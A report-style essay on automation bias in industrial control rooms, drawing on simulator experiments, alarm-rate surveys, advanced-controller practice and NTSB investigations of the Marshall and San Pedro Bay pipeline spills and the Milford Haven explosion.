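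Rankings of automation levels depend heavily on whether the test includes a failure. *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared degrees of automation for controlling a steam generator. Operation by consent, which corresponds to approval mode, and high automation gave the best overall results. The approval-mode aid in AutoCAMS also gave the best results while it was working, and its harm to manual skill appeared only after the researchers removed the aid.

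### Whether experience protects operators

Most of these participants were students, and licensed operators might do better. The NRC's earlier experiments found that novices and formerly licensed operators had similar workload on simple, rule-based tasks, with some differences in detail. This supports using novices to study workload. But Watkins and colleagues point out that the programme has not examined experienced operators' trust in automation, so the comparison does not show whether experienced operators would catch more wrong outputs.

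In *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018) studied five licensed crews at the Halden simulator in two accidents that the written procedures did not fully cover. In the first accident, a small leak in one steam generator was followed by a larger rupture in another, which hid the effects of the leak. Crews had to isolate both generators, but neither the procedures nor the displays made clear that the one with the small leak was damaged. In the second accident, the normal response was to find and isolate the leaks, but these could not be isolated.

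Andersen and colleagues found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports an existing view and discount the rest. Some crews also made errors by applying habits from their own plant to the simulated one, which was different. The researchers concluded that the procedures strengthened these tendencies.

That conclusion is tentative because every crew had the procedures, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers were re-analysing recordings from an earlier study. The advice also came from a document, not an AI system. Still, the crews were in a similar position to an operator whose aid recognises only part of a fault, because the guidance appeared to fit and they had to search for evidence that it did not.

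Experiments in other fields also find that experience reduces automation bias without removing it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed earlier studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and found the bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. Stein describes flight-simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said they would not.

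Medicine provides the largest body of controlled research, including the best recent figures for AI. In a randomised study that Stein cites, clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the level without AI. If the gains and losses simply add up, the AI would do more harm than good once it was wrong in 20 to 28 per cent of cases, which is close to the one-in-five threshold from AutoCAMS. A clinician reading a written case has no alarms or falling pressure to deal with, so these figures do not transfer directly to a control room.

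### Many correct recommendations, then an error

Operators in a working plant would use an aid hundreds of times, and their behaviour could change as they did. Manzey and colleagues describe two opposing processes. Each time the aid is right, the operator learns that checking was unnecessary, so trust rises and checks become shorter. Skipping a check usually has no bad result, which encourages the operator to skip the next one. A visible error has the opposite effect, and a much stronger one.

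The 88 students tested both processes. Half saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The aid then gave each student either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before the critical wrong one. The table shows how many students followed that wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | 5 correct diagnoses first | 20 correct diagnoses first |
|---|---|---|
| No wrong diagnosis | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

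Seeing one wrong diagnosis cut the share of participants who followed the later one from 20 to 5 per cent. The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. This seems to conflict with the explanation in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) that people over-rely on automation because it has worked well for a long time before its first failure. But five correct diagnoses may already have been enough to establish trust, and 20 diagnoses in two hours is too short a history to show what a year of good advice would do.

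An early error also affected trust and checking differently. Students' ratings of trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. They opened 97 per cent of the necessary readings throughout, even as their trust returned, compared with 92 per cent among students who had seen no error. A survey of how much operators trust an aid may therefore be a poor guide to how carefully they check it.

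*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviews 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice, mostly in medicine. Only 51 (19 per cent) dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. It also defines separate effects that a trial should measure. To illustrate these, suppose researchers test four groups of operators on the same upsets.

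| Experience with the aid | Aid during the test | Upsets handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | Off | 70% |
| None | On | 85% |
| One year | On | 78% |
| One year | Off | 60% |

The immediate effect of the aid is 85 − 70 = +15 percentage points. The habituation effect, the change from getting used to the aid, is 78 − 85 = −7. The global effect is the sum of these two, 78 − 70 = +8, which is what the plant gains from having the aid. The skilling effect, the loss when operators who are used to the aid have to work without it, is 60 − 70 = −10.

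A trial that switches the aid on and off at random for the same operators can miss that working with the aid makes them worse without it. After a year, it would compare 78 with the aid to 60 without it and find a gain of 18 points, more than twice the true benefit, because the unaided score already reflects that decline. Wang and Baiocchi instead propose giving some people the aid throughout and others never, while the rest start or stop at different times. The formaldehyde experiment measured only something close to the immediate effect.

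Their method assumes that the algorithm stays fixed during the trial and gives a single recommended decision. They note that many language models do not meet these assumptions, although people can get used to them too.

### Distrust and good advice

Operators can also trust an aid too little. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids: The impact of time pressure* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) found that people working with an aid mostly performed worse than the aid would have alone, and that their departures from its advice did more harm than good overall. In *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023), people looking for conflicts between aircraft were more accurate than those working without an aid when the aid was right, but made more errors when it was wrong. Ignoring the aid altogether would have avoided the extra errors but lost the gain in accuracy.

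Wang and Baiocchi cite studies in which an algorithm's early mistakes led people to rely too little on its later advice. In a plant, false warnings would be a common cause of this, since they could far outnumber the true ones, as in the tank example. Accident investigations describe how operators responded to computer alarms they had learned to disbelieve.

In AutoCAMS, students who had reason to distrust the aid after seeing an early error opened more readings but did not take significantly longer to accept a correct diagnosis. This is encouraging for aids whose advice an operator can check on the screen within half a minute, but it may not hold for checks that take far longer, such as the dairy operator's trip to the milk container.

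The NRC experiment gives weaker evidence that participants relied too little on the automation. Their trust in it was only moderate, although it was right on nearly nine steps in ten. They performed worst at watching a single instrument for a change, and on that task they used the automation's answer only 47 per cent of the time. Watkins and colleagues suggest that relying on it more might have helped. But the automation gave its answer only after five minutes of monitoring, so some participants may have acted before then.

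The timing of the advice may matter too. Rieger and Manzey found that an aid reduced the harm from time pressure only when its advice came after the person had made their own assessment. Giving advice at that point would also make it harder for a wrong diagnosis from the aid to shape what an operator expects to see. During an upset, however, operators who must finish their own diagnosis first lose most of the time that the aid could save them.

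### Training with errors

Warnings are the easiest remedy to provide but the least effective. Everyone in the AutoCAMS experiments heard that the aid could fail, yet many still followed it or waited for it. Practice with actual errors works better, but the evidence is limited. Failures fell from 9 of 44 students to 2 of 44 among those who had seen an error, which is only just statistically significant (exact test, p ≈ 0.05). The data are also consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 14 per cent in the second group, so they are not enough to support the full tenfold credit when the advice is wrong.

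Parasuraman and Manzey go further and conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The two findings are compatible if training reduces the bias without eliminating it, which is how Stein reads the aviation evidence. He also cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable for the outcome made fewer errors of both kinds, while following a procedure did not give the same protection. Adding a second person did not help people notice problems that the automation had failed to flag. A plant that relies on a supervisor to catch what the operator and the aid have both missed should test separately whether the supervisor does so.

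Because people learn to distrust only the function that failed, drills would need to include both wrong recommendations and faults that produce no warning. They would also need enough correct advice to keep operators from rejecting everything. How often the drills should be repeated is unknown. The benefit of one early error lasted through a two-hour session, but Manzey and colleagues caution that in real work these effects develop over months and years.

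## Records and surveys from working control rooms

Simulator sessions last a few hours, but plants keep years of records. Control systems log alarms, acknowledgements and setpoint changes, and regulators and engineers have surveyed operators about how they work. Few of these records involve an AI aid, but they show the conditions in which an operator would receive its recommendations, and how operators have treated older kinds of computer control outside experiments.

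### Alarm rates against the recommended rates

In the 1990s the Health and Safety Executive, the British safety regulator, commissioned a survey of alarm systems in chemical and power plants. *Alarming performance* (Bransby and Jenkinson, 1998) reported that operators in the survey received about five alarms every ten minutes on average. The EEMUA 191 guide, which grew out of this work, recommends fewer than one every ten minutes in steady running and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

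In *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance*, Reising and Montgomery (2005) compared those targets with one to three months of logs from each of 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America. The consoles averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, with a median of 1.77. About a third met the target for steady running.

No console met the target for upsets. The two that came closest never exceeded 20 alarms in ten minutes, but they may not have had a serious upset during data collection. Of the 37 consoles, 24 had more than 100 alarms in at least one ten-minute period, a rate at which EEMUA expects operators to stop using the alarm system.

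The averages include start-ups and shutdowns, which raise them, but the companies found it easier to supply data from their better consoles, which lowers them. *Alarm handling* (2011), a briefing note from the Energy Institute, a British professional body, gives much higher figures, which it attributes to Matrikon, a company that sold alarm software.

| Measure | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
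|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak alarms per 10 minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms that stay on (average) | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

The first two rows are inconsistent. In the power column, 2,000 alarms a day would be 14 every ten minutes, not 8. The figures therefore allow only a rough comparison, but the plants were several times over the target by either row.

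The last row matters for AI advice because marking a recommendation as high priority will not make it stand out if a third of all alarms have high priority. Foord's *Human factors result in alarms and trips failing* describes a Mediterranean gas platform where 3,000 of the 6,000 alarms had top priority. Its operators said the priorities gave them no idea which alarm to answer first.

Operators can stop paying attention to alarms at rates well below an alarm flood. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms, which came at a rate of 300 to 400 a day, according to the Energy Institute. That is about 2.4 every ten minutes, almost exactly the average for the 37 consoles.

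One site in Reising and Montgomery's study cut its average alarm rate by about 75 per cent in six months by repeatedly repairing or removing the alarms that sounded most often. It still had alarm floods after major upsets, when operators would most want advice.

### The time an alarm takes

For an earlier study, Reising and two colleagues filmed operators handling upsets in simulator training. They recorded what the operators did, how often, and how long each step took, and calculated an average of 49 seconds per alarm. Research on workload suggests filling no more than 80 per cent of a person's time, so they allowed about a minute per alarm (49 / 0.8 = 61 seconds). Ten alarms in ten minutes would then fully occupy one operator. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* describes an experiment in which the alarm rate also had no effect until it reached about that level.

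The 49 seconds are much shorter than the ten minutes IChemE allows for each alarm because the ten minutes include the process delay, during which the operator can attend to something else.

At the average rate of the 37 consoles, alarms would take up 19 per cent of an operator's time. A flood of 100 alarms in ten minutes would bring 82 minutes of work. An aid that correctly traced those alarms to one cause could save most of that work, since the students in the AutoCAMS advisory groups took only 28 seconds to accept a diagnosis. It would make the flood worse if it only added its own messages to the list.

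Times from working plants are harder to interpret, because the logged interval between an alarm and its acknowledgement measures only how soon somebody pressed a key. Bransby and Jenkinson began their report to HSE with an invented incident, reprinted by Foord, which they based on real events from their survey and one plant trip that somebody had watched. Alarms arrive at more than 30 a minute for twenty minutes, and the operator keeps silencing the horn while he tries to save the unit. He does not open the alarm list until half an hour has passed. By then it runs to eight pages, and he misses a high level in a tank that later releases gas. A log of how fast he silenced the horn would have suggested that he was paying close attention to the alarms.

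Moskowitz, Seider and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Predictions of Alarm and Safety System Performance*, developed models of operators' response times and validated them with data from an industrial plant. They point out that the most critical alarms sound so rarely that plants often have little or no data on them. Most logged response times therefore come from less critical alarms, and analysts have to extrapolate from these to the most critical ones.

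### Acknowledging without acting, and suppressing

Often the right response to an alarm is to acknowledge it and do nothing else. Some alarms duplicate others or only report that a pump has stopped as planned. In one petrochemical plant that the Energy Institute describes, nine alarms produced 85 per cent of all alarm activity. One of them sounded 921 times in a week, or about once every 11 minutes. An operator who investigated it each time would have had little time for other work.

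Foord writes that operators with no time to read the messages can do little but press "acknowledge all" or put a sock in the horn. Operators who press "acknowledge all" may also acknowledge the one alarm that needed a response. Foord reports that many organisations admitted to high alarm rates, and almost none of them trained operators in what to do when too many alarms arrive.

In advisory mode, an operator who clears an AI recommendation in this way loses only the advice, but in approval mode the same quick click would carry out the action. If a plant puts an "accept" button among the alarm controls, operators may therefore move valves out of habit, without thinking.

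Suppressing an alarm goes further because it also prevents later warnings. If a broken sensor sets off an alarm every 15 seconds, suppressing it lets the operator hear the others, and plants have formal procedures for doing so. Foord describes how operators got around those procedures at a plant that handled liquefied natural gas. Its alarms could not sound again until someone reset them by hand, so operators deliberately left irritating ones unreset, with no record to show others that those alarms were disabled.

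A suppressed alarm could also mislead an AI aid. If the aid reads the alarm list instead of the measurements, it may treat the condition as normal. An operator who knows about the suppression can allow for this, but one who has just come on shift may not know about it.

Written responses would help in all these cases, since they separate the alarms that need action from those that don't. Bransby and Jenkinson very rarely found a site that had one for every alarm, though the nuclear power station they visited did. An alarm without a written response would be unlikely to pass the specificity test for a protection layer.

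### Waiting for another person

Control-room operators often have to ask someone to look at the equipment. Bransby and Jenkinson tell of an operator whose screen showed that a valve had closed but not why. The operator phoned a colleague, who eventually found that a scaffolder had slipped and shut off the valve's air supply. No sensor had recorded this, so an AI aid using the same data could not have detected it. Someone in the plant can also check whether a pump is really running, and this kind of independent check catches wrong advice.

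But the answer came more than half an hour after the alarm, whereas the operator in the earlier worked example had ten minutes. Some procedures build in such a delay. Foord writes that during the first Channel Tunnel fire, the alarm procedure began with checking that the alarm was not false, which contributed to a significant delay in warning the train driver. The investigators recommended removing that step.

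Waiting for a supervisor has similar advantages and drawbacks. The Finnish technology site ETN reports on a survey of industrial data networks by the IT company Advania. In many critical installations, a second specialist must check a change before anyone makes it, and users want an AI system to explain what it proposes, why, and with what risks. Advania's network head also wants a plan for undoing the change. These rules make sense for a network, where an engineer can usually choose when to make a change, but in a plant upset, the time spent getting a second opinion is part of the response time.

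Delay can also make a recommendation out of date. A nitrogen flow that was right when the aid proposed it may be wrong twenty minutes later if the pump has stopped or the pressure has dropped further. The aid therefore needs to withdraw or recalculate advice that nobody has acted on, and show the operator that it has done so.

### Leaving matters to the next shift

An operator at the end of a night shift may reasonably leave a stable but imperfect plant alone until the day engineers arrive. Many repairs need a maintenance crew anyway. The alarms that stay on, 50 to 100 of them at the plants in the table, largely come from problems that somebody has put off fixing.

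The next operator may not learn what the previous one knew. At another liquefied gas plant in Foord's paper, liquid at −160°C leaked into an ordinary steel pipe, which can become brittle at that temperature. Staff discovered the leak before anything escaped from the pipe. An investigation found that somebody had recently tested the low-temperature trip and left it in the test position. At a power station, a trip failed its annual test, and a year later it failed again because nobody had repaired it.

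An AI aid gives operators more to hand over at shift change. If one operator rejects a recommendation for a good reason, such as a sticking valve, and the aid repeats it on the next shift, the incoming operator sees only the recommendation unless the handover included the rejection and the reason for it.

### Manual control and narrowed limits

Operators also change how much the computers can do, most simply by switching a control loop to manual so that the valve stays where the operator puts it. This is correct when a sensor has failed, and in the formaldehyde experiment it was the first step in saving the tank. But a loop in manual does not respond to its setpoint. If the system is in approval mode and sends that loop a new setpoint for nitrogen flow, the screen may show that the operator has accepted it even though the valve does not move.

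The other changes concern advanced controllers. The most common kind is the model predictive controller, like the one at the Nanjing air-separation plant. These controllers adjust many valves and setpoints together, typically every minute, and push the unit towards its most profitable limits. They normally work in closed-loop mode, but operators set the range within which they may move each variable.

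Boder, who runs a consultancy for such controllers, writes in *Switching off* that the problem he has seen most often is operators narrowing those ranges. A refinery once called him in about a fluidised catalytic cracker, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products. The operators had switched off the optimiser that coordinated several controllers there and left it off for a long time. Over the years they had narrowed most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, until the optimiser had almost nothing left to adjust.

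Each of those changes may have been sensible. An operator who knows that a pump vibrates above a certain flow is right to cap the flow, but the cap becomes a problem if it stays in place after the pump is repaired. An AI recommendation that keeps to the configured limits will then be feasible, but it may be far from the best action available because of a restriction whose reason everyone has forgotten.

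### Why operators switch advanced controllers off

According to Boder, operators may switch off a controller because its model omits a limit they care about or because the plant has changed since engineers built the model. An operator who was on leave during the training has never learned how the controller works, and Boder considers that a legitimate reason to switch it off. Some operators prefer to run the unit themselves. Operators also tend to turn off all of a large controller when one part performs poorly.

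Operators can lose trust in a controller even when it is right. Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues give an example in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* from a paper machine, where two steam pressures control the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance makes both moistures too high, and the second steam pressure reaches its maximum before it can correct the second moisture. With two separate controllers, the first moisture returns to target and the second stays too high. The predictive controller raises the first steam pressure further, which brings the second moisture closer to its target but pushes the first below its own. An operator used to separate controllers may think the predictive controller has overreacted.

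Forbes and colleagues, whose team included engineers from Honeywell and Saudi Aramco, warn that an operator who does not understand such moves may switch the controller off each time, possibly for the rest of the shift. Others may leave everything to the controller and blame it for every problem. The paper recommends showing operators where the controller expects to take the process and which limit is holding it back. This would also help with AI recommendations, since operators could compare the prediction with what happens.

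### How long operators leave the controllers on

A controller's service factor, the share of time it is on, is the best long-run measure of whether operators accept computer advice. It is based on what operators do, unlike a questionnaire about their opinions of the system, and on most sites they can switch the controller off whenever they like. It also covers months or years of ordinary shifts, including nights, which is far longer than any simulator experiment.

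The service factor has a serious weakness, because a controller can be on and still have little influence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a controller is on 95 per cent of the time, but operators have fixed seven of the ten variables it is meant to adjust. Its service factor is 95 per cent, but it has about 29 per cent of its intended freedom (0.95 × 0.3). A plant should therefore also track how many variables are free to move. Forbes and colleagues list saturation, when a controller runs up against its limits, among the indicators in common use, but they found no standard way of monitoring these controllers. One company's service factor may therefore not be comparable with another's.

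A few sites solve this by locking the limits, so that operators can change only the essential ones or switch the controller off. According to Boder, this stops operators from making a controller ineffective while leaving it on, and switching it off forces engineers to deal with the cause. But a good operator can no longer correct one bad variable and keep the rest. Most plants let operators change the limits, and for an AI aid that seems the better choice as long as the log records every change. Engineers can then see from partial rejections which part of the advice is wrong.

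A high service factor also does not show that operators would notice a bad move. At the Nanjing plant, the operators left the controller on until an alarm sounded, even though they did not understand its moves, and those hours would count as acceptance. The same limitation applies to the share of recommendations that operators accept, which is easy to collect in a pilot of an AI product.

Acceptance can also fall years after a successful start. In a 2010 survey that Forbes and colleagues cite, 33 per cent of Japanese users of predictive controllers named dealing with declining performance as a major problem. The model stops fitting the plant as the feed, the equipment and the way the company runs the plant change. An AI aid that learned from the plant's old data would face the same changes, so good acceptance in its first months is weak evidence that operators will still accept it in its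 fifth year.

### What logs leave out

Engineers have tried to judge operators' responses from logs alone. *A Data-driven Approach to Improve Control Room Operators' Response* (Tamascelli, Scarponi and colleagues, 2021) analyses 26,473 records from July to November 2017 at an ammonia plant owned by the fertiliser company Yara. Most dated from a power outage that shut the plant down, when the rate often exceeded 1,000 a day. The researchers looked for cases in which an operator acknowledged an alarm and the same instrument raised another within 30 minutes, which they treated as a sign that the operator's action had not worked. They found 119 such cases and trained a model to predict them.

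The model was 99.5 per cent accurate, but only because such cases were rare. It detected 2 of the 41 in the test data. When the researchers lowered the warning threshold, it detected about 37 and gave about 73 false warnings.

The larger difficulty is interpreting the 119 cases, because the log contains the acknowledgement but not what the operator did next. A second alarm may mean that the operator did the wrong thing or nothing, that a correct action needed more than 30 minutes to take effect, or that a sensor was faulty. Conversely, if an operator ignores an alarm and the disturbance dies out by itself, the case counts as a success.

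Most plants also store an audit trail of operators' actions. *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, an article from the control-system supplier ABB, lists setpoint changes, the opening and closing of valves, and the starting and stopping of equipment among the recorded actions. Bántay, Dörgö and colleagues had to rebuild the logs from a hydrofluoric acid alkylation plant, which makes a component of petrol, to link each alarm's start and end to the actions it had triggered. The rebuilt logs show what operators did after an alarm, but they omit phone calls, work by field staff and anything the operator looked at and decided to leave alone.

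The simulator logs that Amazu and colleagues used to predict failures were easier to interpret than plant records, because the researchers had created the faults themselves. In a real plant, someone first has to establish what was wrong and whether an action was needed.

Experienced operators may not agree on how useful an alarm is. In *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015), qualified operators at a British plant, each with at least three years' experience, rated alarms during two simulator exercises. They classed alarms as needing action, needing a check, worth noting, of little use or a nuisance, using a questionnaire first published in Bransby and Jenkinson's report. Thirteen operators did the first exercise, and the second produced six usable sets of ratings. Agreement was 0.175 in the first and 0.196 in the second, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance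 and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.8.

In the first exercise, five operators said one alarm needed action, three said it needed a check, four said it was worth noting and one called it a nuisance. All thirteen agreed that another alarm needed action. The categories are vague and the operators had no instructions beyond the form, so some of the disagreement may come from different readings of the categories. Still, when a log shows that an operator did nothing, an analyst cannot assume that a competent colleague would have acted.

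This also limits what a plant can learn from a log of accepted and rejected recommendations. A rejection may mean that the operator knew the advice was wrong, did not understand it or had no time to read it, and engineers would fix each of these differently. The plant can ask operators for a reason when they reject advice, but in an alarm flood they will pick whichever reason is quickest to enter. It therefore also needs to interview them afterwards, while they still remember what they knew.

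## Accident investigations: computer alarms that operators judged false

Control-room logs rarely show why an operator dismissed a warning, but accident investigators can interview the operator. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency, investigated two oil pipeline spills, one at Marshall, Michigan, in 2010 and one off Huntington Beach, California, in 2021. It found that in both cases staff received correct leak alarms from a computer and repeatedly concluded that the pipeline was not leaking.

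### How the leak alarms worked

Neither computer was AI in the modern sense. Both ran leak-detection software that calculated from measured flows and pressures. The Marshall software was a "Real Time Transient Model", according to a control-room document that the Canadian news site The Tyee (2012) posted. In simplified form, such a system calculates

imbalance = oil pumped in − oil delivered − increase in the oil stored in the pipe.

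If nothing is leaking, the imbalance stays close to zero. The software estimates the stored oil from readings such as pressure and temperature, and raises an alarm when the imbalance passes a threshold. The Marshall system had separate alarms for 5 minutes, 20 minutes and two hours, with the shortest indicating the largest leak.

The leak calculation becomes unreliable when the pipe is not full. If the pressure falls far enough, some of the oil turns to vapour and forms a pocket in the line, which pipeline staff call column separation. When the pumps restart, oil fills the pocket before much of it reaches the far end, so the software may report a leak where there is none. But oil escaping through a rupture also leaves a pocket, so a large leak can produce the same condition in which staff have learned not to trust the alarm.

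As with an AI aid, sensors feed a model, and what happens after the calculation is the same: the output appears on a screen, someone decides whether to believe it, and a pump runs or stops. One difference is that the leak software did not identify a cause or recommend an action. At Marshall a human specialist did both, so the specialist's role was the closest to that of an AI in advisory mode.

### Marshall, 2010

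Line 6B carried crude oil 293 miles from Griffith, Indiana, to Sarnia, Ontario. Its owner, the Canadian company Enbridge, ran it from a control centre in Edmonton. NTSB's *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012) puts the rupture at 17:58 on 25 July 2010, when Enbridge was in the last minute of stopping the pumps for a planned ten-hour shutdown. A crack nearly seven feet long opened just downstream of the Marshall pumping station.

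| Time | Signal | Who interpreted it | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:58 | Marshall station stops by itself; three alarms | Operator, first shift | Effects of the planned shutdown |
| By 18:03 | 5-minute leak alarm | Leak-detection analyst, first shift | Column separation |
| 04:12 | 5-minute leak alarm during the first restart | Analyst, second shift | Column separation |
| 04:24 to 04:57 | More leak alarms; almost no pressure after Marshall | Analyst and shift lead | Column separation, so keep pumping |
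| 07:36 to 07:42 | Many leak alarms during the second restart | Same team | Column separation again |
| 10:16 | Pressure drop that an operator had found in the records | Regional manager | Computer or instrument fault |

The first analyst gave his explanation within about two minutes of the leak alarm. The alarm then cleared, as these alarms do when oil stops flowing, and the operators stopped worrying about the low pressure. The pressure at Marshall stayed at zero for the rest of the shutdown.

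The next shift took over at about 20:00. Its operator and one of its shift leads told investigators that nobody had mentioned the alarms to them. Enbridge required staff to pass on certain information at a shift change but did not require them to write it down.

At 04:04 the new operator restarted the line, and a leak alarm followed eight minutes later. The analyst, who had 20 years of experience as an operator, blamed column separation. He then noticed that nobody had set up the software to account for a pumping station closed for an inspection, which gave him another reason to doubt the alarm. Enbridge required a shutdown if the column had not recovered within ten minutes. A colleague pointed out a draft procedure that allowed more time if staff first calculated how long the line would take to fill. The shift lead made that calculation with the pumps already running and got about 20 minutes.

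The operator started a larger pump, but the pressure downstream of Marshall never rose above 3 pounds per square inch. He told the operator at the Sarnia terminal that either the line had drained "or else I'm leaking". By about 05:00 he was pumping 396,000 gallons an hour, and Sarnia had received 71,062 gallons in total. The shift lead told him to stop.

At 06:35 a shift lead phoned the on-call supervisor, with the analyst on the line. The supervisor saw two choices, to treat the alarms as a leak or as column separation and try another restart. The analyst called the alarm false because the software was unreliable when there was vapour in the pipe, and the supervisor approved another attempt. The Sarnia operator told investigators that he had raised the possibility of a leak with the shift leads and the analyst, who dismissed it. The second restart ran from 07:20 to 07:52. The operator said,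 "Something about this feels wrong," just before going off shift.

The third shift's operator searched the records and found the pressure drop from the evening before. A shift lead then asked the regional manager whether to send someone to walk the line. The manager did not think so and was willing to let the control centre start the pipeline a third time. At 11:17 a gas utility worker phoned to report oil in a creek, and a minute later staff closed the valves on either side of the rupture.

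The response time, from rupture to valve closure, was 17 hours and 20 minutes. About 843,444 gallons spilled. The NTSB estimated that Enbridge pumped 683,436 gallons of this, or 81 per cent, into the broken pipe during the two restarts. The other 160,000 gallons include everything that escaped in the ten hours before the first restart. Acting on the wrong diagnosis therefore released much more oil than failing to notice the leak. The clean-up had cost about $767 million by October 2011, and some 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, though nobody died.

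### San Pedro Bay, 2021

Beta Offshore, a subsidiary of Amplify Energy, operated the California pipeline, which ran about 17 miles from the offshore platform Elly to a pumping station in Long Beach. In January 2021, two container ships dragged their anchors across the pipe in a storm, and nobody told Beta. Cracks grew in the damaged section until it leaked on 1 October.

NTSB's *Anchor Strike of Underwater Pipeline and Eventual Crude Oil Release* (2024) lists eight leak alarms, and the crew stopped the pump after each one.

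| Leak alarm | Pump stopped | Pump restarted | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:10 | about 17:10 | about 17:40 | Blamed water in the oil and let the line settle |
| 17:52 | about 17:53 | 19:03 | Looked for a leak on the platform |
| 19:15 | 19:42 | about 20:29 | Called in a superintendent, who rebooted the leak software |
| 20:39 | 20:43 | about 21:12 | Switched to another flow meter |
| 21:23 | 21:24 | about 21:44 | Found no fault in the platform's meters or valves |
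| 22:01 | 22:33 | 23:15 | Stopped the pump and tried again |
| 23:30 | about 02:20 | 05:11 | Compared flows by hand and sent a boat to look for oil |
| 05:28 | 06:04 | Not restarted | Asked for another search in daylight |

The boat's crew found the oil at 08:09. The pump ran for about seven of the nearly 14 hours between the first alarm and the final stop.

The controllers had several reasons to doubt the first alarm. A tank that separates water from oil had failed that afternoon, so the line held about 50 per cent water instead of the usual 0.5 per cent. The crew had fixed the tank about ten minutes before the alarm. The controllers had also been receiving alarms about lost communication with the shore all day, including six in one two-hour period. The day controller told investigators that he had taken the leak alarm for another communication fault because "it happens to us all the time".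 The NTSB found no correlation between communication losses and leak alarms in the alarm data.

The software also wrongly placed the leak at "Mile 0", on the platform itself, while the oil was coming from the underwater section several miles away. It worked out the location from two pressure meters about 17 miles apart, a method that is less accurate for smaller leaks. Staff searched the platform repeatedly, found no oil, and took this as a sign that the alarm was false. Similarly, if an AI aid detects a real fault but names the wrong cause, an operator who checks the diagnosis and finds it wrong may reject the warning too.

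Overnight the crew measured the flow at both ends by hand for two hours and found 16 to 20 barrels an hour missing. They stopped the pump and sent out the boat, whose crew searched in the dark with a spotlight and found nothing. The controller started pumping again one minute after the boat crew reported this.

About 588 barrels (25,000 gallons) of oil escaped, most of it while the crew was troubleshooting. The federal pipeline regulator, the Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), estimated that about 34 barrels escaped in the five minutes after the first alarm. That figure probably includes oil that had escaped earlier, since it implies a rate of about 400 barrels an hour, some twenty times the loss the crew measured.

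Amplify blamed the delay on faulty readings from the leak-detection system, according to Upstream's *Amplify Energy cites faulty leak detection system for delayed response* (2021). This explanation is partly fair, because the system gave the wrong location for the leak. But it correctly detected that there was a leak, and Beta's written procedure required staff to shut down and isolate the pipeline whenever the system indicated one.

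### Milford Haven, 1994

Operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, had too many alarms to use, rather than one particular alarm that they dismissed. On 24 July 1994 a thunderstorm disturbed the whole refinery, and staff shut down every unit except one. *Explosion et incendies, Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary by Direction risques chimiques, describes how several valves in that unit closed after a low-level alarm. When the level recovered, one of them stayed shut although the control room showed it as open. Liquid had nowhere to go, and several vessels overfilled.

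The operators eventually tried to send the excess to the flare, a stack that burns off unwanted gas. The flare system was overloaded, and a corroded pipe broke. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports a release of about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid, 26 injuries and a rebuilding cost of around £48 million.

HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists the false valve signal, the excessive number of alarms, and screens that gave no overview of the process. It also criticises the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. An AI aid that relied on the valve signal would have made the same mistake as the operators. Comparing the liquid flowing in and out, as the pipeline software does, would probably have shown that a vessel was filling up. But in an alarm flood, that result would have been one more message unless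 the system prioritised it.

### Explanations that survived every test

At both pipelines, staff had a familiar, harmless explanation for the alarms that was often correct. According to the second Marshall analyst, three of five calls about leak alarms in a typical shift turned out to be column separation. That explanation was less plausible at Marshall, because column separation is most common at high points and the land there is nearly flat. Staff had attributed only three earlier leak alarms on record for Line 6B to column separation, none of them near Marshall. The NTSB found that neither shift had examined the elevation profile or the alarm history before attributing the alarms to column separation.

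The staff also tested the column separation explanation in a way that could hardly refute it. They would accept it if pumping restored the pressure, and if pumping did not, they concluded that the separation was severe and needed more oil. In California, a new alarm followed each of the seven restarts within 10 to 17 minutes. A leak would produce that pattern, but excess water or a faulty meter might too, so the restarts did not help the crew identify the cause, and each one released more oil.

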